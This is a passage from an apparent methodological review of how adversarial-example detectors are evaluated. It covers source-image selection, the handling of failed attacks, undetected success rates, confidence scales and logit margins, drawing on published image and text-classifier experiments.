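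Random noise or simple contrast changes, with the same limit on the change to each pixel, caused at least one classifier to mislabel about half of the images (9,615). Adversarial examples made from these fragile images transferred much more often than those made from the other images.

Ozbulak and colleagues found fragile images with little computation by dividing the classifier's second-highest probability by its highest. A ratio close to 1 means that the top two labels had nearly equal probabilities. The next table gives average transfer rates from a large vision transformer to AlexNet, an older convolutional network, for the 10% of images with the lowest ratios, for all images, and for the 10% with the highest ratios.

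| Attack | Lowest ratio (hardest) | All images | Highest ratio (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 20 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 62.4% |
| Momentum version of FGSM | 80.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |

With PGD, an experimenter could report almost any transfer rate by choosing the source images. This choice affects the momentum attack's transfer rate less because the attack succeeds on nearly every image.

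Random sampling is a much smaller danger. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images, the most common size in ImageNet studies, and found that transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the most extreme samples. For PGD in the table, the extremes were 28.1% and 40.4%. The standard error of a 34% rate in a sample of 1,000 is about 1.5 points, so chance alone would put the extremes of 10,000 samples roughly 11 points apart. Two research groups that each draw one random sample should usually get rates within 4 points of each other. A larger gap suggests that at least one group did not sample at random, or that their attacks differ.

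Ozbulak and colleagues suggest dropping the easiest and hardest images, which cut the largest difference between samples from 12.5 to 7.6 points. Like any inclusion rule, however, this changes the population. Without the easiest and hardest tenths, the average PGD transfer rate in the example drops from 34.2% to 31.5%. Drawing a fixed share of the sample from each difficulty band would also make the results steadier, without changing the average.

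These experiments measured attacks and did not test detectors. By the selection identity, the choice of source images biases a detection rate only if it is related to detection. The size of the alteration could plausibly link the two. In the PGD example, adversarial examples from the easiest tenth of source images needed an average L2 alteration of 5.70, compared with 9.76 for the hardest tenth. Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers are better suited to small alterations, since they caught only 21% of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 but all of the Carlini–Wagner L2 examples, which alter images less. A test set built from fragile images might therefore inflate a squeezing detector's detection rate. Ozbulak and colleagues' data cannot confirm this, but an experimenter can easily check it by computing the detection rate separately at different levels of the classifier's confidence in the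 source image.

### What papers do with failed attacks

Many papers drop failed attacks. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) train a second network to recognise attacks from the first network's hidden activations, and advise using only examples that cause a misclassification. Yoo and colleagues discarded all failed attacks in their main experiments.

Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, because a failed attack leaves the classifier's label correct and so does no direct harm. There may also be nothing to detect, as when an attack on a sentence stops after changing one word harmlessly. Xu and colleagues exclude failed attacks from their AUROC because it is unclear what a detector should output for them.

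The problem is worst where attacks rarely work. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, TF-adjusted produced only about 80 usable examples from some 1,700 attempts. Yoo and colleagues judged this too few and left the attack out for that dataset, so their benchmark covers 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier instead of 32. If they had kept the 80 examples, a detection rate of 90% would have had a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The examples would also have been unusual, since they came from the few reviews where a tiny change of wording flipped the label. But an average over the remaining combinations leaves out this attack on SST-2, even though its 5% success rate is a good result for the defender.

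Whether an attack has failed also depends on whether one takes the attacker's view or the system designer's. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a picture of a ship as a dog, and the classifier labels it as a truck. Xu and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier outputs the target class. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a system's designer does not know the attacker's target and may regard any changed label as a success for the attack. Under the stricter definition, an evaluation that drops failed attacks also drops some inputs that the classifier mislabeled.

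The number of failures also depends on the retry policy. Ozbulak and colleagues tried up to five randomly chosen target classes per image. If each try has an independent 30% chance of success, the attack will succeed on 83% of images within five tries. The failure rate would then be 17% if counted per image, but 70% if counted per try.

### Detection rates on failures

Xu and colleagues' separate rates for successful and failed attacks were as follows.

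| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% |

Their explanation is that squeezing changes the prediction less when the attack has not moved the input to another class. The detector still seems to flag failures several times as often as clean inputs, but the evidence is thin. The rates for individual attacks imply about 65 failures on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, and the detector flagged two of those nine. That is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 60%, so on CIFAR-10 the detector may flag failures no more often than clean images. On MNIST, the range is roughly 11% to 32%, well above the false positive rate.

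Counting failed attacks as adversarial inputs can change a comparison between detectors. Xu and colleagues compared their method, feature squeezing, with MagNet, which trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input) on clean images and flags inputs unlike them. At equal false positive rates on MNIST, feature squeezing detected 69.08% of all attempted attacks and MagNet detected 91.77%. Among successful attacks alone, the rates were 78.75% and 95.61%, so the gap narrowed from 23 percentage points to 17. On CIFAR-10, neither rate changed by more than about a point, as expected when so few attacks failed.

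The effect can be much larger. In an appendix, Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks when measuring how well two detectors separated clean texts from attack attempts. AUROC changed little for TextFooler and PWWS but fell drastically for BAE and TF-adjusted. They attributed the small change to success rates of nearly 100%. This explanation fits the IMDB film reviews, where TextFooler succeeded 99% of the time and PWWS 97%, but not the news headlines, where the rates were 81% and 57%. Failed attacks on headlines may have left traces that the detectors could pick up.

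Because AUROC is an average over adversarial inputs, one can estimate how far it should fall. With success rate q,

AUROC(all attempts) = q · AUROC(successes) + (1 − q) · AUROC(failures)

If failed attacks are indistinguishable from clean texts, the detector's AUROC on them is 0.5. For TF-adjusted on IMDB reviews with BERT, the success rate q is 0.11 and the AUROC on successes is 0.987. The combined AUROC would be 0.55, close to guessing, even though the detector separates nearly every successful attack from the clean texts. For BAE, with a q of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.969 on successes, it would be 0.80. Yoo and colleagues warn that a low detection rate in this kind of test does not show that an attack is good at evading detection, since many of its attempts may simply have failed.

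Researchers should therefore exclude failed attacks from the detection rate but still report them, partly because a failed attack can do damage in some applications. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that classifies reviews to learn what customers think of a film. A fake review distorts the result even if the classifier labels its sentiment correctly, because no customer wrote it.

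### The undetected success rate

A more basic reason to count failures is that a classifier which resists attacks protects the system before the detector does anything. The detection rate on successes gives no credit for this. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, therefore measure the share of all attack attempts that fool the classifier and also escape the detector. For N targeted attempts, with target tᵢ, detector score d and detection threshold θ, this undetected success rate is

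U = (1/N) · (number of attempts with f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ and d(x′ᵢ) ≤ θ)

For an untargeted attack, the first condition becomes f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the true label. If S is the attack's success rate and D is the fraction of successful attacks that are detected, then U = S · (1 − D).

Suppose an experimenter attacks each of two systems 1,000 times, and their detectors have the same false positive rate. Each detector also flags 20% of failed attacks, as Xu and colleagues' detector did on MNIST.

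| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 900 | 100 |
| Successes flagged | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Successes not flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Undetected success rate | 9% | 4% |
| Failures flagged | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| Alarms as a share of all attempts | 83% | 24% |

A paper that drops failures would report detection rates of 90% for X and 60% for Y and would recommend X, although more than twice as many attacks get through it. Including the failures in the detection rate makes the comparison even more misleading, because Y then appears to miss 76% of attacks, even though most of those attacks failed against its classifier.

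D and U can rank two detectors differently only if the detectors are tested with different classifiers or different attack attempts, because otherwise S is the same for both. The classifiers differ whenever each detector comes with its own, as in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Their detectors redraw the input image from the network's internal features and flag it if the result is too far from the original. They compared a capsule network, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers, with two convolutional networks. One convolutional network redraws the image using only the features of the predicted class, and the other uses all its features. The results below are for targeted attacks on MNIST, with thresholds set to flag 5% of clean validation images. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

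| Classifier | FGSM: success / undetected | Carlini–Wagner: success / undetected | Carlini–Wagner successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 3% / 0% | 99% / 2% | 98% |
| Convolutional, predicted class only | 16% / 0% | 89% / 8% | 91% |
| Convolutional, all features | 37% / 0% | 100% / 47% | 53% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the capsule network more often than the convolutional network in the second row, but fewer of the successes went undetected, so success rates alone would have favoured the wrong system. Undetected success rates alone can also mislead. All three are zero for FGSM, even though it fooled the last network 12 times as often as the first. That difference would matter once an attacker found a way around the detector. It is best to publish S and U together, since a reader can calculate D from them.

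The undetected success rate, U, has two further limits. It is zero for a detector that flags every input, so it cannot be interpreted without a false positive rate. Qin and colleagues plot one against the other. U may also be low only because the experimenter used a weak attack. If an attack fails because it ran for too few steps, U makes the system look more robust than it is. Such failures do not inflate the detection rate on successful attacks, although a weak attack's successes may be unrepresentative.

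### Two related measures

Malinin and Gales had proposed nearly the same measure a year earlier under the name joint success rate. An attack counts as zero if it fails to change the prediction or if the detector catches it. Their terms are reversed, with "positive" meaning an input that the detector accepts as natural, so their false positive rate is the undetected success rate.

Their published figure is harder to interpret because they set a different threshold for each attack, at the equal-error point, where the share of attacks that succeed undetected equals the share of clean inputs flagged. Iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 had a joint success rate of at most 15% against their best system, which had seen FGSM examples in training. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but ignored the detector. At that threshold the detector also flags up to 15% of clean images, up to three times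 Qin and colleagues' 5%, so the two groups' results are not comparable even though they use the same underlying measure.

The equal-error point also makes detectors look better when the attack is weak. Suppose a useless detector flags a random share f of everything it receives. The undetected success rate is S · (1 − f), and setting this equal to the false positive rate, f, gives f = S / (1 + S). Against an attack that always succeeds, the joint success rate is 50%, as expected from guessing. Against an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, it is 9%, which looks excellent. With a fixed false positive rate of 5%, a reader would see an undetected success rate of 9.5% beside a success rate of 10% and know that the detector had contributed almost nothing.

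Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, use a third version. They alter every image in the test set and calculate the fraction that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. They require the classifier to be wrong because many altered images did not fool it. They treat every altered input that the system rejects as properly handled, whether or not the attack worked. Confidence-thresholded robust error, a later measure for classifiers that can refuse to answer, follows similar logic.

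Their denominator includes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, whereas Xu and colleagues attack only correctly classified ones. This hardly matters on MNIST, where Qin and colleagues' capsule network mislabels 0.6% of clean digits and fails to flag 0.2%. Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-10 classifiers have error rates of about 8%, so the choice of denominator could add several percentage points to their undetected success rate. A paper should state which denominator it uses.

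### Attackers who try again

The undetected success rate treats each attempt separately. This suits a system in which an alarm blocks only one input and the attacker can send another. Out of every 1,000 attempts, 90 get past system X and 40 get past system Y, so Y is safer.

The order of X and Y can change if an alarm has consequences for the attacker. Xu and colleagues describe an online classifier whose operator can identify and block malicious clients. In malware detection, for example, an attacker may need only one harmful file that the classifier accepts, and an operator who notices the failed attempts can step in before that happens. Suppose the first alarm ends the attack and attempts are independent. If u is the chance per attempt of an undetected success and a is the chance of an alarm, the attacker wins with probability u / (u + a). For X this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.83), or 10%. For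 Y it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.24), or 14%. X is now slightly safer because its detector is better at catching successful attempts.

If the detectors never flagged a failed attack, the attacker could keep trying without risk until one fooled the classifier. The chance of winning would then be 1 minus the detection rate on successful attacks, or 10% against X and 40% against Y, so the ordinary detection rate would be the right measure in this case. Alarms on failed attacks lower the attacker's chance against Y from 40% to 14%, which a paper that discards failures cannot show.

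Honest users also trigger alarms, so an early warning can be false. With Xu and colleagues' MNIST rates, and again assuming independence, the probability of at least one alarm is 89% for ten failed attacks and 33% for ten clean images. An operator who blocks clients after a single alarm would soon lose many of the honest ones, and would do better to look for clients whose alarm rate stays high.

An operator may also see many more inputs than the number of attempts in a paper. TextFooler queried the classifier an average of 558 times for each IMDB review, and PWWS 1,681 times. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier can make these queries without the operator seeing them and submit only the finished text, but one who has to query the live system first sends it hundreds of partly altered reviews, most of which do not yet fool it. Test sets made only of finished, successful examples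 contain none of these inputs, so they cannot show how soon the detector would have detected the attack.

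## Choose the scale on which confidence is measured

A confidence filter usually sets a minimum probability, such as 99%. This guarantees only a small logit margin, and above 99%, examples with very different margins get almost the same probability.

### From logit margin to probability

Let t be the wrong class that the classifier predicts, K the number of classes and κ the example's logit margin. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(Zₜ) gives

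pₜ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(Zⱼ − Zₜ))

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. None of them has a logit above Zₜ − κ, so each term is at most e^(−κ), and

pₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ))

The probability equals this minimum when all the other classes tie. At least one of them lies exactly κ below t, so the probability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + e^(−κ)), the formula's value for two classes.

| Logit margin | Minimum, K = 2 (maximum for any K) | Minimum, K = 10 | Minimum, K = 1,000 |
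|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.957 |
| 40 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With ten classes, any inclusion threshold up to 0.9995 admits both a margin of 10 and a margin of 40.

Solving the two formulas for κ converts a probability threshold q into limits on the margin. An example needs a margin of at least ln(q / (1 − q)) to pass, and any example with a margin of at least ln((K − 1)q / (1 − q)) passes. For q = 0.99, these limits are 4.6 and 6.8 with ten classes, and 4.6 and 11.5 with a thousand. Between the limits, whether an example passes depends on the remaining classes. On ImageNet, an example with a margin of 5 has a probability of 0.993 and passes if only one other class has a non-negligible probability, while an example with a margin of 10 has a probability of 0.957 and fails if the other 999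 classes are tied.

### When the probability rounds to 1

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, which makes the problem worse. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measure the margin against all the other classes together:

m = Zₜ − log Σ exp(Zⱼ)

This is the log-odds, m = ln(p / (1 − p)), and it lies between κ − ln(K − 1) and κ. Standard software calculates p as 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Once m is large enough, adding e^(−m) to 1 changes nothing, so p rounds to exactly 1. This happens when m reaches about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit and 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format.

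In 32-bit arithmetic, an unusually strict threshold such as 0.99999 can separate margins of 10 and 40, but no threshold can separate 20 from 40. In bf16, even margins of 10 and 40 both give a confidence of exactly 1.

### Attacks that continue after confidence reaches 100%

In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) ran attacks well past this point. They took 2,500 ImageNet images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, then used them to attack each network for 500 iterations. After every iteration, they recorded the highest logit, its softmax probability and whether the example also fooled the other two networks.

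Their first attack raised only the target class's logit. Confidence reached 100% almost immediately, but further iterations still made more examples transfer to other networks. A ResNet-50 classified three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph as "radio" with 100% confidence, although their "radio" logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine validation images, the highest logit on this network was about 52 for any class and about 23 for "radio".

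The second attack raised two wrong classes together. Confidence stayed near 0.6 while transfer again increased, so a filter on either confidence or the logit margin would have discarded these examples as weak. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, a confidence of 0.6 corresponds to a margin of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. Of the three measures, only the raw logits were unusual. Raising κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack does not produce this combination of unusual logits and low confidence, because that attack lowers the strongest rival relative to the target, although Ozbulak and colleagues liken the two attacks.

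Neither attack limited how visible its changes were, so a subtle attack might not reach logits in the thousands. The experimenters also dropped the 200 to 500 examples per pair of networks that had not transferred after 500 iterations, so their transfer curves end at 100% by construction.

In a follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) ran two standard attacks, BIM and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack with κ = 40, for 100 iterations on ResNet-50. Averaged over 1,000 examples, confidence reached about 100% after a couple of iterations, slightly sooner with BIM. But the logits kept rising, especially with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

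### A detector based on extreme logits

Ozbulak and colleagues turned this observation into a simple outlier test. For each class, they collected the winning logits of correctly classified training images and found the first and third quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃. The detector flags an input if its winning logit exceeds

Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁)

With k = 3, the detector flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images in each of five combinations of dataset and network. For each network, k was then set to the smallest value that flagged no training or test image, and these values ranged from 2.2 to 4.9. This choice guarantees a false positive rate of zero on those images, but the rate could be higher on new ones.

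The paper reports that the test covers 26% of the "adversarial space" on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. To calculate coverage for each class, it takes the highest logit that any adversarial example reached and finds what share of the range from zero to that logit lies above the detection threshold. Coverage is therefore not a detection rate, although one of the paper's tables describes it as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. If the threshold is 20 and the most extreme of 500 examples reaches 100, coverage is 80%, even if the other 499 examples are below 20 and the detector misses them all.

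The test catches examples with logits above those of genuine images, including some that would look weak if measured by their softmax output. It misses any example whose logits stay within the normal range, as they usually do in a minimal attack. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the test can easily stay below its threshold, and they offer it only as a first check that needs little computation.

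Some attacked inputs have unusually low logits, so a test that flags only extremely high logits would miss them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) compared correctly classified MNIST digits with FGSM examples, misclassified digits and unrelated images. The correctly classified digits tended to have higher minimum and maximum logits, but the softmax function removed most of this difference.

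### Four scales compared

Experimenters can measure confidence as the probability p, as −log(1 − p), as the logit margin, or as the gap between the two highest probabilities. The next table applies all four to invented outputs of a ten-class classifier, using natural logarithms.

| Logits | p | −log(1 − p) | Logit margin | Top-two probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, and nine at 0 | 0.943 | 2.86 | 5 | 0.936 |
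| 5, one at 0, eight at −100 | 0.993 | 5.01 | 5 | 0.987 |
| 10, and nine at 0 | 0.9996 | 7.80 | 10 | 0.9995 |
| 40, and nine at 0 | 1.0000 | 37.8 | 40 | 1.0000 |
| 100.4, one at 100, eight at 0 | 0.599 | 0.91 | 0.4 | 0.197 |

The probability p is familiar, but it hides differences among confident examples. The scale −log(1 − p) spreads these examples out and nearly equals the log-odds, m, when confidence is high. It ranks examples in the same order as p, so a filter on either scale keeps the same ones, apart from rounding. If software rounds p to 1, −log(1 − p) becomes infinite. Calculating it from the logits as log(1 + e^m) avoids this, as does adding up the probabilities of the other classes to get 1 − p. Those small probabilities stay accurate long after p has rounded to 1, up to an m of about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic, according to Barron and colleagues.

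The logit margin does not level off. Carlini and Wagner preferred logits to probabilities in their attack partly because probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude and logits usually by only one. But the margin ignores every class below the second. The first two rows have the same margin, although in one, nine classes tie for second behind the wrong class, and in the other, one class is second and the rest are far below it.

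The gap between the two highest probabilities levels off near 1, just as p does. Their ratio does not have this problem in exact arithmetic, because p₂ / p₁ = e^(−margin). *SafetyNet* uses this ratio as its "classification confidence", although a higher ratio means the classifier is less certain. It rejects CIFAR-10 images with a ratio above 0.25 (a margin below 1.4) and ImageNet images with a ratio above 0.5 (a margin below 0.7).

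Any measure that only compares the scores of the top two classes also leaves out which class came first. In a targeted attack, the experimenter should subtract the highest logit among the other classes from the target class's logit, which gives a negative number if the attack missed its target.

### One threshold on different classifiers

Even on a well-chosen scale, the same confidence value can mean different things for different classifiers. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes the margin and the probability but not the label. Dividing them by a constant called the temperature, T, is a common way to adjust a classifier's confidence. With two classes, a margin of 8 gives a probability of 0.9997 at T = 1. At T = 2, the margin is 4 and the probability is 0.982, so the same input no longer passes a threshold of 0.99.

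In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked a film-review classifier at several temperatures. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 89% at every temperature, but its average confidence on adversarial examples was 86% at the normal temperature, 50% at a very high one and 99.95% at a very low one. A 90% inclusion threshold would remove essentially all the adversarial examples at the very high temperature and almost none at the very low one.

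The temperature also changed which attacks succeeded. After the word-substitution attack PWWS, accuracy was 20% at the normal temperature and 59% at the very low one, because the search had almost no variation in confidence to guide it. Much of this apparent robustness disappeared when Raina and colleagues recalibrated the classifier. Image attacks can stall for a similar reason. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that almost all of one CIFAR-10 model's gradients had rounded to zero, and that dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

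The logit margin is just as sensitive to scale. *Defensive distillation* trains a network at a high temperature and then runs it at T = 1, which makes its logits much larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. A margin cannot exceed this sum, so a margin of 10 would be exceptional on the ordinary network and small on the distilled one.

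Training and architecture also affect a classifier's confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image models such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on ImageNet, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied, whereas older ones tended to be overconfident. ConvNeXt's confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average, and adjusting its temperature cut this to 1.6. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary networks with 71 counterparts trained to resist attacks. The resistant networks were generally less confident on both clean and attacked images, so a fixed probability threshold would tend to discard more of their adversarial examples.

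Calibrating the classifiers first would make their confidence on clean inputs more comparable, but would not give the threshold a natural meaning for adversarial examples. A calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the clean inputs it classifies with 90% confidence, but it is wrong on every successful attack, whatever its confidence.

### Which scale to filter on and report

If all the detectors in a comparison protect the same classifier, the logit margin is the best scale for a filter. It does not saturate, and the experimenter can set it directly with κ. The filter may still keep more examples of some target classes than others, because typical logits differ between classes, so it is worth counting how many examples of each class remain.

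If the classifiers differ, the experimenter can divide each margin by the median margin of that classifier's clean inputs. With medians of 8 and 16, a relative threshold of 1.5 means a margin of 12 on one classifier and 24 on the other. Changing the temperature then has no effect, because it rescales the attacked and clean margins equally. Percentiles of the clean margins also remove the effect of temperature, but all examples with margins beyond those of every clean input get the same percentile. Croce and Hein propose another scale-free measure as an attack objective. It subtracts the true class's logit from the highest other logit and divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For a misclassified example, the measure compares the predicted class with the true class. The true class may not have the second-highest logit, so this measure cannot replace the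 logit margin in a filter.

A paper should report the inclusion threshold in logits, the number of classes, the temperature and the numerical precision. It should also give the spread of margins before and after filtering, and include probabilities for readers who are used to them. Publishing the raw logits lets others convert them to any scale and find examples that raise the logits of two classes at once.

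The same plot should show clean inputs, measured by the margin of their predicted class, because readers need them to judge what counts as high confidence. In *SafetyNet*'s tests, clean images had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet, so a 90% threshold would be below average for the CIFAR-10 classifier and above average for the ImageNet classifier.

A plot that includes clean inputs can also show that a test set is too easy. When Kalita and Singh raised the PGD budget to 8/255, treating low confidence as suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.023. Reversing the rule to treat high confidence as suspicious would give 0.977, which is higher than the 0.888 reached by the best detector they tested on those images.

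## Set the confidence of adversarial images

An experimenter can control the confidence of adversarial examples by filtering them after the attack or by changing the attack itself. Filtering also removes the source images of the discarded examples. Raising κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack produces a more confident example from the same source image, so test sets at different confidence levels stay comparable as long as the attack keeps succeeding. Researchers varied confidence through the attack in several image experiments between 2017 and 2019. Higher confidence improved detection for some detectors and worsened it for others.

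### Why confidence can help or hurt a detector

The detector in *SafetyNet* reads the last layers of the classifier. It reduces each unit's activation to one of two or four levels, and a support vector machine compares the resulting pattern with stored examples. *SafetyNet* reports that high-confidence adversarial examples have more abnormal patterns, which makes them easier to detect. A minimal attack such as DeepFool disturbs the activations only enough to flip the label. When such an attack runs for more iterations, the classifier becomes more confident in its label for the adversarial examples, and the detector catches them more easily.

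The paper gives no detection rates at different confidence levels, but another experiment provides indirect evidence. The researchers made one set of CIFAR-10 examples to fool both the classifier and their own detector, and another to fool both the classifier and a different detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier's hidden layers. Clean images had an average confidence of 95%.

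| Attack | Average confidence, activation-pattern detector | Average confidence, neural-network detector |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 74% | 96% |
| L2 | 69% | 97% |
| Fast gradient sign | 75% | 79% |
| DeepFool | 74% | 74% |

Every attack on the activation-pattern detector produced low-confidence examples, as one would expect if high confidence reveals that an image is adversarial. The L0 and L2 attacks on the neural network produced examples that reached the confidence of clean images. A rule that rejects low-confidence images therefore helps the activation-pattern detector far more. The rule rejected 54% of the L2 examples made against that detector and 5.5% of those made against the neural network, compared with 7.2% of clean images.

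*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) combines two kinds of test that respond in opposite ways to an image's distance from the decision boundary. The noise test adds random noise to the image and sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The step-count test runs an attack on the image and counts the steps until the label changes. Clean images usually pass both, because random noise rarely changes their label but a deliberate attack does so within a few steps. The detector flags an image if any measurement is too high.

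An adversarial image just past the boundary fails the noise test because noise easily moves it back across. Making the image resist noise pushes it further from the boundary, which raises the step count. Yu and colleagues observed this on 1,000 ImageNet images. After about 100 iterations of such an attack, the noise scores began to overlap with those of clean images, and at almost the same point the step counts began to separate. By 400 iterations, the middle ranges of the step counts for clean and attacked images hardly overlapped.

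The next table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 20%. The attacker knew about all the tests. The rows differ only in the attack's learning rate, which controls the size of its steps. The combined detector includes a second version of the step-count test, which caught almost nothing here.

| Learning rate | Noise test | Step-count test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
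| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Random guessing would flag 20% of the attacks. The step-count test does no better at the lowest learning rate, and the noise test does much worse at the highest. An experimenter who tested only one of them at one learning rate could have reported a detection rate anywhere from 7% to 72%. Combining the tests gives steadier results, but it assumes that clean images resist noise and lie close to the decision boundary. Both assumptions hold less well on CIFAR-10, where the combination's worst detection rate was 37%. Yu and colleagues recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold.

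Confidence and distance from the boundary are different measures in this experiment. The attack aimed to give the target class the same probability that the true class had on the source image, so an adversarial image's confidence might look normal even though its step count does not. Yu and colleagues avoided pushing the probability to 100% because that would raise the noise score. The score is 2 if noise takes an image from full certainty in one class to full certainty in another, but only 0.4 if it changes two probabilities from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%. High confidence therefore makes an image easier to detect if noise still changes its label, and harder to detect if the label stays the same.

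### Attacks that continue past the boundary

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, the paper that introduced the neighbour-distance detector, left attack confidence to future work, but it compared BIM-A, which stops when the label flips, with a version of BIM-B that always runs for 50 steps. The table gives the AUROC for BIM-A, then BIM-B. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

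| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.684 / 0.987 | 0.772 / 0.996 |
| Variation | 0.916 / 0.255 | 0.816 / 0.973 | 0.841 / 0.869 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.996 / 0.998 | 0.825 / 0.998 | 0.876 / 0.997 |

In eight of the nine cases, continuing past the boundary made the examples easier to detect, though sometimes only slightly. The exception was the variation detector on MNIST, which did worse than guessing on BIM-B.

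In these tests, the researchers trained and tested each detector on the same attack. They also trained the detectors on CIFAR-10 examples from FGSM and tested them on other attacks. The variation detector then scored 0.027 on BIM-B, compared with 0.973 when trained on BIM-B. With random units switched off, the classifier's output tends to vary more on FGSM examples than on clean images, so the detector learns to flag high variation. BIM-B examples lie so far past the boundary that the output varies less on them than on clean images, and only 4% of them had the higher variation that the detector flags.

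The two scores add up to 1 because this detector uses a single measurement, so training only determines whether high or low values count as suspicious. No choice of training examples would make it work on both versions of BIM. On a test set with equal numbers of BIM-A and BIM-B examples, its AUROC would be about 0.42 if high variation counted as suspicious and 0.58 if low variation did.

### Retraining a detector at each margin

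Lu and colleagues' detector did worse as κ rose, even when they retrained it for each value. They also trained one detector on examples from all five values of κ. They used the classifiers from the original work on the neighbour-distance detector. These are the results of both kinds of training for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

| κ | AUROC, trained at this κ | Detection rate | AUROC, trained on all five | Detection rate |
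|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.842 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 0.832 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 0.822 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 0.820 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 0.821 | 42% |

With separate training, performance falls until κ reaches 20 and then hardly changes. Lu and colleagues report detection rates without false positive rates, so the AUROC is the safer comparison. On MNIST, it fell from 0.892 at κ = 0 to 0.778 at κ = 30 but recovered to 0.819 at κ = 40, so it does not always decline steadily as κ rises. They also cite another group's 2018 finding that high-confidence examples can get past this detector.

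Joint training unexpectedly made the detector worse, even though it used five times as many adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC mostly at low margins, by 15 points at κ = 0 but only about one point at κ = 20 and above.

To choose the right one of the separately trained detectors, an operator would need to know the attacker's κ. Their scores average 0.884 over the five values of κ. The jointly trained detector, which an operator could use without knowing κ, averages 0.827. A paper that reported the first average as the performance of one detector would overstate it by almost six points.

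The same experiments also involve choosing which adversarial version of an image to keep. The elastic-net attack extends the Carlini–Wagner attack by also penalising the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. It finds several adversarial versions of an image, and the experimenter keeps either the one with the smallest L1 distance or the one with the smallest combined distance. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 65% under the first rule and 43% under the second, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.822. The attack and κ were the same in both cases, and Lu and colleagues trained the detector on matching examples each time.

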